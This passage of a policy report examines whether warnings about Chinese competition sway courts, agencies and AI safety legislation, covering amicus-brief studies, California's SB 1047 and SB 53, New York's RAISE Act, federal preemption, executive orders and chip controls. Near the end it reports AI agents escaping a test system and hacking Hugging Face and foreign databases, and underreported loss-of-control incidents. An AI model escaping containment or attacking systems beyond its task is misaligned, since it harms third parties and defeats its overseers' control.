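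The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich judges had evidence that a model repeated protected text, while the London judge proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion stored no images. Together, they would encourage a developer to train its model outside Europe and prevent it from reproducing its training data.

### Where developers train

Stability trained on Amazon's computers in the United States. British officials wrote in their economic study that they knew of no frontier models being trained in British data centres, but they distinguished training a model from designing it. Staff in Britain design frontier models, and this work added about £2 billion to the economy in 2024. Google DeepMind still has its headquarters in London. A strict copyright law may therefore lead companies to do their copying abroad but keep their researchers at home.

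Even the copying done for AI training may have left Britain for reasons other than copyright law. Training needs huge numbers of chips and cheap electricity, and British industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the developed world. Japan is the best comparison because it has allowed most commercial training since 2019. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones, and Japan was not among the leaders. A permissive rule may help, but it has not been enough to attract frontier developers to Japan. Britain has a larger AI sector than any EU country despite its stricter law on commercial training.

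OpenAI opened its first foreign office in London in 2023 and its first Asian office in Tokyo the next year, so its choice of offices does not show a preference for lax copyright. In December 2025, six weeks after Rowland's refusal, it signed a preliminary agreement with the Australian company NextDC for a data centre campus in Sydney worth about A$7 billion. Microsoft announced a $17.5 billion investment in India the day after the country published its licensing proposal. These announcements count against predictions that investors would shun Australia and India. They are weaker evidence about where companies will train models, because companies also build data centres to serve local customers, and Microsoft must have planned its investment long before the proposal appeared.

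American developers have had little reason to move training abroad. They have trained models in the United States on the assumption that fair use protects them, and two California judges have largely agreed. If a higher court ruled against them on generative AI, Japan would be an obvious place to go, and its limits on copying for enjoyment would matter much more.

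## Statistical studies of briefs and lobbying

In a single case such as *Qualcomm* or *Myriad*, nobody can observe what the judges would have done without the warnings about competitiveness. Researchers can partly overcome this problem by comparing many decisions. No published study appears to have tested whether competitiveness arguments change decisions, but political scientists and lawyers have measured the effect of briefs, comments and lobbying in general.

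The closest work on claims about foreign rivals concerns AI policy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) sorts testimony from the Senate's 2023–24 AI hearings into themes and finds that industry witnesses often described AI as a contest between hostile countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar claims from companies' policy submissions. OpenAI, for example, wrote that a patchwork of AI rules risked "undermining America's leadership position". Google asked for a single national framework under which "American AI innovation can thrive". Google's phrase mentions no rival, so a program that counted every patriotic reference would confuse growth arguments with competitiveness arguments. Neither work compares decisions made with and without such claims.

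### Half a century of Supreme Court briefs

Kearney and Merrill (2000), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court*, recorded the result of all 6,141 cases that the Court heard and decided from its 1946 term to its 1995 term. The number of amicus briefs rose by more than 800 per cent in that time. The petitioner, the party that asks the Court to take the case, usually wins, probably because the justices tend to take cases that they think a lower court got wrong. Kearney and Merrill's benchmark was the petitioners' 60 per cent win rate in cases without amicus briefs.

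Amicus briefs for petitioners were associated with a success rate less than one percentage point above the benchmark. Briefs for respondents did better, with petitioners winning just under 53 per cent of the time when they faced such briefs. Kearney and Merrill suggest that respondents more often have lawyers who are new to the Supreme Court, so a good amicus brief can supply what those lawyers missed.

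They also found that a party with one or two briefs in its favour and none against did 4 to 11 points better than the benchmark, but most of that advantage disappeared with three or more briefs. Even the smaller effect lost statistical significance once they accounted separately for four frequent filers: the federal government, the states, the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO union federation. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013), who doubt that all filers have equal influence, cite the article for the claim that the side with more briefs is more likely to win. That claim is stronger than the article's results support.

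Disputes over new technology now attract far more than three briefs. Google's supporters filed 47 in *Gonzalez*, and Judge Stein accepted 56 in the OpenAI litigation. If the earlier pattern still holds, another brief that warns of lost American leadership probably adds very little.

Kearney and Merrill also examined 427 cases in which the Court cited a single amicus brief in its opinion and clearly ruled for or against the side the brief supported. Those briefs were on the winning side about as often as briefs in general. The second of the four questions set out at the start, whether the decision-maker mentioned the argument, therefore needs caution, because a justice or clerk may look for a useful citation after the vote.

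The federal government's briefs were the main exception. Petitioners won about 77 per cent of the 578 cases in which the government supported them as amicus, and about 34 per cent of the 296 in which it supported the respondent. Kearney and Merrill then controlled for the other frequent filers, one-sided support, cited briefs and lawyers' experience. Government support for the petitioner still roughly doubled the petitioner's odds of winning, and support for the respondent roughly halved them. The study did not control for the strength of each side's legal case.

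### Patent briefs

In *Patent Amicus Briefs*, Chien (2011) studied 844 briefs from patent cases that the Supreme Court and the Federal Circuit decided between 1989 and 2009. A brief typically cost $10,000 to $20,000 to prepare, while the drug industry spent $271 million on lobbying in 2009.

The side with more amici won 37 of 68 cases in the Federal Circuit and 7 of 13 in the Supreme Court, slightly more than half in each. Chien found no detectable effect on whether the patent owner won, although only a very large effect would show up in 13 Supreme Court cases. Briefs seemed to matter more when the Supreme Court was choosing which cases to hear. It took 10 of 22 patent cases in which someone had filed a brief at that stage, and 1 of 49 in which nobody had. But interested parties file briefs in the cases that are already the most important, so Chien says her data cannot show whether the briefs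 caused the difference.

The courts again usually followed the government's advice, doing so on 27 of 30 briefs, including 10 of the 11 on the merits in the Supreme Court. Chien also ran plagiarism software on four Supreme Court decisions. On average, 8 per cent of the text matched the government's brief, compared with 2.5 per cent for a sample of other amici's briefs. Much of the overlap consisted of citations to the same earlier cases, so it does not prove that the justices copied the government's reasoning.

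These results are of little help in assessing the Justice Department's statement in the OpenAI case. The two studies mostly cover appeals, and Stein is a trial judge. The successful briefs also concerned many subjects, and neither study separates a brief's legal analysis from its arguments about the national interest.

A company's business model predicted its position better than its industry did. Firms that license patents without making products supported the patent owner 98 per cent of the time, while publicly traded companies did so 32 per cent of the time. Firms on both sides tell courts that their position is good for American innovation, so a judge has reason to check how each one earns its money.

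### Facts that nobody tested

In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts*, William & Mary law professor Allison Orr Larsen found that justices increasingly cite amicus briefs for facts, many of which come from advocates, arrive late in the case and were never tested at trial (account quoted in IPWatchdog, 2018). In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), for example, Justice Samuel Alito cited a figure that more than 88 per cent of American companies check their employees' backgrounds. The figure came from the brief of a trade association of background-checking firms, which gave no source for it.

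The practice matters more as the number of amicus briefs grows. *The Amicus Machine*, which Larsen wrote with Neal Devins, quotes a count of nearly 800 briefs in the 2014–15 term, with at least one in 98 per cent of cases. A warning that an industry will move abroad can reach a court in such a brief, as the drug manufacturers' warning did in *Chakrabarty*. Larsen's research shows how an untested forecast could enter an opinion, but not how often one has changed a result.

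### Comments on regulations

Before an American agency issues a regulation, it normally publishes a draft and invites anyone to comment. It must consider the comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignores important ones. Researchers can compare the draft with the final rule and see whose requests the agency met.

Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments. Business sent 57 per cent of the comments, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation. The rules came from four federal agencies that dealt with workplace safety, labour standards, railroads and highways, subjects that involved little competition with foreign technology companies.

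Lobbyists have another chance to influence a rule when the White House reviews the draft through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 reviewed rules and the records of meetings between officials and outside groups. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that, in their study, more lobbying was associated with larger changes and the process tended to favour business. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

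Newer studies give reasons to doubt that a rule change matching a commenter's request proves the commenter's influence. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, counted individual requirements instead of whole rules. If agencies drop or rewrite most of the requirements they propose, many commenters who ask for a change will appear to have won it.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched 70,075 comments to particular requirements in rules that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2010 and 2022. The agency revised 69.0 per cent of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the rest. The difference was smaller among requirements within the same rulemaking, and could have been due to chance. Controversial rules may both attract more comments and need more rewriting. The agency revised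 requirements that drew an opponent about as often as those that drew a supporter, and most of its revisions were to requirements that no commenter had mentioned.

*DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 matched sets of comments, draft provisions and final provisions. The final text adopted wording from the comment in 13.8 per cent of the sets and answered the concern in the agency's own words in 15.8 per cent. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4 per cent, and in the rest the comment and the rule only shared a topic. A human checker confirmed four-fifths of the sets labelled as borrowed wording. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, found agencies more responsive in economically important rules, where they made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Agencies agreed to clarify wording more often than to change policy. Commenters who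 make competitiveness arguments usually want a change of policy, so their chance of success is lower than that average.

Agencies also cite comments without following them, much as judges cite briefs from the losing side. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to help their rules survive in court.

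Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This suggests that officials should ask businesses for the evidence behind claims about China, although the study counted sources without classifying arguments and so does not show that those claims in particular lack support.

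### Choosing winnable cases

The main difficulty in all these studies is that no one chooses at random which side to support. Suppose government lawyers can predict outcomes well enough to file only for sides with an 80 per cent chance of winning. Those sides will then win 80 per cent of the cases even if no judge reads the briefs. A researcher who compares that rate with the 60 per cent benchmark will report an effect of 20 percentage points, all of it due to the lawyers' choice of cases.

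The Supreme Court often invites the government to file briefs, so the government does not always choose its cases. In Chien's sample, 17 of the 30 briefs responded to an invitation, though the government still chose which side to support. Fourteen of those 17 addressed whether the Court should hear a case. The Court refuses most petitions, so advice to refuse one will often match the Court's decision, whether or not the justices relied on it.

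Lawyers' skill is another explanation. The political scientist Kevin McGuire attributes almost all of the government's success to lawyers who have appeared before the Court more often than their opponents. Owens and Wohlfarth (2014), in *State Solicitors General, Appellate Expertise, and State Success*, matched comparable cases and found that lawyers from a state's specialist appeals office were also significantly more likely to win than other state lawyers. If skill wins cases, an argument about foreign rivals may look effective because a good lawyer wrote the rest of the brief.

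Private groups also choose which decisions to try to influence. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns directed at agencies, suggests that groups may decide whether to mobilise based on how likely they think they are to succeed. Selection can also bias results the other way, because a company may spend most when it expects to lose. Trade associations warned the Ninth Circuit about the AI industry only after Judge Alsup had allowed a huge class action against Anthropic. A simple count of such emergency filings would therefore make the warnings look useless or even harmful.

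### Why a dozen cases cannot settle it

The following invented figures illustrate what could be learned by counting who won the disputes from the railroads to AI. Suppose the government supported the new technology in six of twelve decisions. If the technology won four of those six and two of the other six, government support would appear to double its chances of winning.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. There are 924 ways to pick which six of the twelve decisions were wins. In 225 of them, four wins fall in the group with government support. Another 37 are more lopsided in the same direction, and 262 are at least as lopsided in the opposite direction. These total 524 of 924, a two-sided p-value of about 0.57. If government support made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear more than half the time.

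Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05. Even 5 wins out of 6 against 1 out of 6 gives a p-value of about 0.08, and only a perfect split would pass. A high p-value does not show that the support was useless, because a sample this small would usually miss a real effect.

Real disputes are harder to classify than hypothetical ones because the sides and outcomes can be mixed. Parts of the government took opposite sides in *Qualcomm*, and Anthropic won on training but not on piracy in the copyright suit against it. The cases historians remember are also unrepresentative, because they are remembered for being important or unusual.

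A larger sample would help. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from one third to two thirds, a study needs about 32 decisions in each group. Detecting a rise from 60 to 77 per cent, the gap that Kearney and Merrill found for petitioners with government support, requires about 115 in each group. If a competitiveness argument raised the rate only from 60 to 65 per cent, which seems more plausible for one argument among many, each group would need nearly 1,500.

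### A study that could find an effect

The Supreme Court hears too few technology cases to provide those numbers, but the federal appeals courts might over several decades. Readers who did not know the outcomes would mark each brief that predicted a gain for foreign rivals, and mark growth and security arguments separately. They would also record the legal question, the lower court's ruling, the side the government took and the length of each brief. Length is relevant because Black (2018) found in *Interested in the Law* that the amount of information supplied to those courts mattered more than the type of group supplying it. The researchers should record the winner, the remedy and how broad the ruling was, since a brief may affect how far a ruling goes without changing who wins, as the government's may have done in *Myriad*.

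Such a study would still face the selection problem. *The Utility of Text* (2014) takes another approach and uses a statistical model of the words in briefs and the justices' votes to estimate how the justices would have voted without some of the briefs. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about why amici file and how justices respond.

Researchers could avoid the problem with an experiment that gives several hundred judges the same invented case and adds a page to half the files, chosen at random, predicting that the industry would move to China. Any consistent difference in the rulings would come from that page. Detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent would take about 350 judges in each half. A second version could ask judges to rule on a stay instead of interpreting a statute, to test whether the argument influences rulings more when judges balance harms, as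 *Qualcomm* weakly suggests. Judges might treat an invented case more casually than a real one, and they would not face dozens of other briefs or the publicity of a real dispute.

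## Laws and lawsuits on the safety of frontier AI

Nobody has run such an experiment on legislators, but comparing early drafts with final texts shows which duties disappeared after companies warned about foreign rivals. Since 2024, governments have produced several such pairs of texts while deciding how to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They want developers to guard against catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

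### California's veto and its second bill

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to turn their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also required yearly outside audits and set fines for a first violation of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training.

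In a letter to Wiener that August, OpenAI said the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that AI mattered too much to American competitiveness and national security for states to regulate it. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so a company that moved to Texas would still have to comply if it did business in the state. A Chinese developer selling in California would have had the same duties, although the bill would not have covered one that sold only in China.

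Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that it selected models by cost and computing power, regardless of whether anyone used them in dangerous settings. He also wrote that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that the bill might curtail innovation. He named no foreign rival, so this was a growth argument. The state's chamber of commerce came a little closer to a competitiveness argument when it thanked him for saving "California's place as the global hub of innovation" from "tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024).

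Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which casts doubt on his main reason for the veto, the threshold. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and places most duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires a state department to review these definitions every year, but if the threshold had been the real obstacle in 2024, Newsom would have wanted a different one in 2025. The duties changed far more than the threshold did. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, but they need not be able to shut a model down. Legislators also removed a plan for outside audits before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue that brings a company under the main duties.

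TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after the veto. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group recommended transparency above all, and SB 53 largely follows its report. Worry about California's lead in the industry therefore probably did shape the law, but the worry was about growth and could do so without any mention of China.

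SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the warning that developers would leave California can be partly checked. That June, days after Anthropic filed to go public, Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the San Francisco company's value at $965 billion. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. The law is mild, so its first months are poor evidence of what SB 1047 would have done.

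### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said such laws would help China win the race for AI leadership. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored the bill.

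Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban on release, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and delayed the start to January 2027. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Hochul presented the result as a common standard with California, and the new text copies much of SB 53. The companies' complaint about differing state rules explains that choice better than the warning about China does.

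### Overriding the states

Companies have also asked the federal government for preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban, including the White House, said that fifty sets of state rules would make the country lose its race with China. The California Attorney General's Office opposed it, arguing that a fast-changing technology needs quick responses, which states can give. In the Senate, Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some child safety laws, but the compromise collapsed and senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since many supporters voted for removal once they had lost.

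President Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. He created a task force to sue states, told officials to list the most onerous state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. A draft that leaked in November had attacked SB 53 by name. The signed order made some concessions to the states' defenders. It names only a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and it exempts child safety laws from the preemption bill that Trump told his advisers to write.

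A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force needs legal grounds to sue. The order suggests two, that state laws burden interstate commerce or that they conflict with federal regulations, and neither depends on what China does. The commerce argument is hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to strike down California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although producers in other states bore most of the cost. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, relying on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislators replaced the law with a narrower one the next month.

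In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI framework that would bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection. The White House proposed no new regulator and no federal duties to replace those in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026.

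### The order that Trump postponed

Before issuing his January 2025 order on AI, Trump repealed a 2023 order by President Biden that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. He gave American leadership as the reason. But the 2024 Republican platform had already promised the repeal, objecting to "Radical Leftwing ideas" as well as to lost innovation, so he would probably have ended the reporting requirement even without the argument about American leadership.

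In April 2026, Anthropic previewed a model that could find and exploit complicated software flaws. The law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of debate inside the administration before the June 2026 order, between officials who feared such models and officials who wanted to avoid new rules. The first group drafted an order inviting developers to show the government their strongest models up to 90 days before wider release, according to *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* by Gizmodo, which obtained a copy of the draft.

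Trump was due to sign the executive order on AI on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). David Sacks, an investor and his former AI adviser, had called him that morning. Sacks warned that the order would hurt the United States in its race with China and feared that voluntary review would one day become compulsory, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Musk has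 denied killing the order.

Other officials told reporters that several chief executives could not attend the signing, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation". Scheduling conflicts cannot be the full explanation, because they would have changed the order's date but not its text.

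Trump signed a scaled-back version of the order on 2 June. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) compares it with the earlier version. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days and bars officials from treating the order as authority for compulsory licensing. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory.

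The cut from 90 days to 30 is smaller than it looks, because the 30 days are counted back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", while the draft's 90 days were counted back from its wider release. If a company gives its partners a model six weeks before the public gets it, the government can still see it about ten weeks before the public does.

The evidence that a competitiveness argument changed a decision is stronger here than in most of the other disputes. Trump made the argument himself on the day he stopped the order, and within two weeks the text changed in the direction Sacks wanted. Some doubt remains because a dislike of regulation would have led him to the same decision.

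The premise is weaker. If the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one and every developer holds back each release for the full 90 days, the lead in public models falls to about three months. It shrinks only once, because the delay moves every release back by the same three months. While officials tested a model, its developer could also keep using it and training its successor. Developers would lose three months of sales on each model, which could slow later research, but the scheme was voluntary, so a company that feared this could have refused.

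### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and separate ones for general-purpose models. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the European Commission on why Europe's economy lagged. He blamed fragmented markets, scarce capital and heavy regulation, including regulation of technology. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules, as more than forty European companies had already done.

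The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and member states agreed on the dates in May 2026. Most duties for high-risk AI will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, will start in August 2028.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but not its duties for frontier developers. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. Two things may explain the difference. The technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late, which was a practical reason to delay those rules. The high-risk rules also apply to many European manufacturers, whereas the frontier duties apply mostly to American developers. Officials worried about European industry therefore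 have less reason to relax the frontier duties.

In *The Reign of Cerberus*, Stephan attributes much of Europe's weakness in technology to its focus on rights and its habit of weighing possible harms more heavily than possible gains. He also presents the opposing view of the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames a lack of financial and cultural support for risk-taking. If Bradford is right, the delay will do little for European AI.

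The fate of the main provisions was as follows:

| Measure | Dropped | Delayed | Weakened | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 to SB 53 | Shutdown ability, outside audits | None | Fines, incident reports | Published safety plans, whistleblower protection |
| New York, RAISE Act | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Start, to January 2027 | Fines | Reports within 72 hours |
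| US, reports under the Biden order | Reports of safety tests | None | None | None |
| US, order of June 2026 | None | Signing, by 12 days | Government access, from 90 days to 30 | Voluntary review |
| EU | Proposed directive on liability for AI harm | High-risk duties, by 12 to 16 months | Paperwork for mid-sized firms | Duties on frontier models |

### Chip exports

Governments also use the competitiveness argument to justify stricter rules. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said weeks earlier that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The ban hurt American firms, chiefly the chipmaker Nvidia, but officials accepted this because it would hurt Chinese developers more.

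Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used the competitiveness argument against the export controls. He said they had failed, cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 per cent to 50, and pushed Chinese customers towards Huawei. Both sides appeal to preserving the same national lead, so that appeal cannot settle whether the controls are justified. Better evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, who said his company's problem was a shortage of chips, not money. This supports the controls, at least in the short run.

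Trump has both tightened and loosened controls on chip sales to China. He blocked sales of one Nvidia chip in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. On 8 December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Three days later he signed the order in which he argued that state AI laws endangered the country's position in the AI race. Publishing a safety framework is unlikely to reduce the country's lead more than selling chips to its rival. In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again, requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies.

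### Whether caution hands the lead to China

People who oppose safety rules on competitive grounds have to show that the rules slow American developers noticeably, that Chinese developers will not slow down too, and that a lead of a few months has lasting value. Their argument depends most on the last claim. According to Fortune, Sacks sees the contest as potentially existential. If the first country to build a far more capable system can keep everyone else from catching up, even a small delay could be disastrous, and normal cost-benefit reasoning does not apply.

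Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has criticised this picture for years. In a 2018 paper, he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed, by pushing both sides to cut corners and making cooperation look naive. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues there is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Chinese policy has concentrated on spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services. He also argues that American companies have promoted the idea of a race partly to avoid regulation, and that the US government may provoke the race it fears.

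Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics can point to Chinese companies. DeepSeek says it aims to build general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described a path to superintelligence. These private ambitions do not prove that a state programme exists, but American labs did not begin as a state programme either. If Chinese companies catch up with American ones, Beijing may adopt their goals. The evidence on the state's intentions therefore supports Ó hÉigeartaigh better than the evidence on companies' intentions does.

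China also regulates its AI developers. Amendments to its Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. In November the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control.

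This only partly undercuts the assumption that American caution would be unilateral. Most binding Chinese rules concern content and data security, not catastrophic accidents. The government put a general AI law on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024 but left it off in 2025, so an announcement that it will speed up does not guarantee a statute. The announcements do show that Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of the technology. According to Bloomberg Government, Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that a slowdown might benefit the world if Anthropic's global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. A reader who accepts the premise about China can see it as a reason to seek such an agreement.

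### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, experimental models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped a closed system and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "The models were told to hack," KQED explained, but nobody had told them to attack another company. About 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

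California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. SB 53 was a poor fit because it treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. SB 1047 had a broader definition, which could include a model acting on its own in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. SB 53's weaker reporting duty therefore had a practical consequence within ten months of the law taking effect.

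Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, according to Xinhua, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. The total penalty would be about $400,000 if a judge counted one violation per incident, or $5 billion if the judge counted one per misled customer and there were a million of them.

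Neither side in California's lawsuit against OpenAI has so far said much about foreign rivals. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesman said Attorney General Bonta had singled the company out over a problem every major lab had found. Bonta makes a growth argument for stricter rules. In the introduction to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls California a global hub for technology and says AI could speed up science and economic growth, but only if companies develop it safely.

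OpenAI would have better grounds for a competitiveness argument than most defendants in this report. An order about testing would regulate how a company makes its models, not what it sells, so Chinese developers would not have to comply. OpenAI could naturally raise this when the judge considers the terms of an injunction, much as Qualcomm's allies raised competitiveness when Qualcomm asked for a stay. But OpenAI has already said that it is isolating its tests better and adding monitors, so it would have trouble explaining why a court order requiring the same measures would make the country lose its lead.

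### The subscribers' suit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down for the sake of safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement among competitors that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

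The subscribers' case is about competition among sellers. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. According to Huamani, the argument about China comes from the Trump administration, which wants American labs to outpace Chinese ones, and not from either side in court. The subscribers could easily add that an agreement to slow down would let China take the lead, but this would do little for them legally, because they already have a theory of harm to consumers and the judge has no reason to care which country's firms gain.

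A safety argument may not help the companies either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against engineers who had agreed not to bid against one another on price, and who said that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The Court held that antitrust law does not let competitors justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The companies have a better defence on the facts, since chief executives who praise the same essay on the same day have not necessarily agreed to anything.

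The case also shows that much of the pressure to hurry is domestic. In July, senior employees of several American labs had signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". An American company that pauses loses customers to other American companies, whatever happens in China. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, and Senator Josh Hawley said he would never agree to one.

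The government has been more tolerant of cooperation to build AI faster. The antitrust scholar Madhavi Singh argues that Stargate, a data centre venture joining OpenAI with Oracle and other companies, breaks competition law. She thinks officials leave it alone partly because they see its members as "national champions" against China, according to Fortune's *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle are collaborating to build Stargate* (2025). If she is right, the competitiveness argument has strongly influenced the decision not to sue, which no court will review.

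### Harm that money cannot repair

Some scholars would leave AI accidents to suits for damages. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers panic about new technologies and write brittle rules that protect established firms, while ordinary accident law adapts case by case. Suits for damages work well for most harms from technology, including copyright infringement. If a developer wrongly copies a book, it can pay the author years later, as Anthropic's settlement with authors showed. A wrongly refused patent costs investors money. If a judge in such a case gives too much weight to a forecast about foreign rivals, the error can be corrected later.

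Damages work less well at preventing disasters. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 billion of harm, and could remove the risk for $500 million. The precaution is worth buying because the expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million and it will sensibly refuse to pay. A company as large as Anthropic could cover $100 billion of harm, but no company could pay for a pandemic, and no payment would bring back the people who died.

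The harm may also cross borders. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. Those patients cannot vote in California, and any civil penalty will go to the state. Opponents of unilateral rules can also point to cross-border harm, because strict American laws would not protect Americans from an accident in a Chinese laboratory. But accidents at home would be just as dangerous, and a developer that leads the world can still cause one.

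The forecast that a strict rule will drive companies abroad is also easier to check than the forecast that it will prevent a catastrophe. Departures would be visible in investment figures and office leases, but if the rule prevents a catastrophe, a company that had to follow it can say that the danger was never real.
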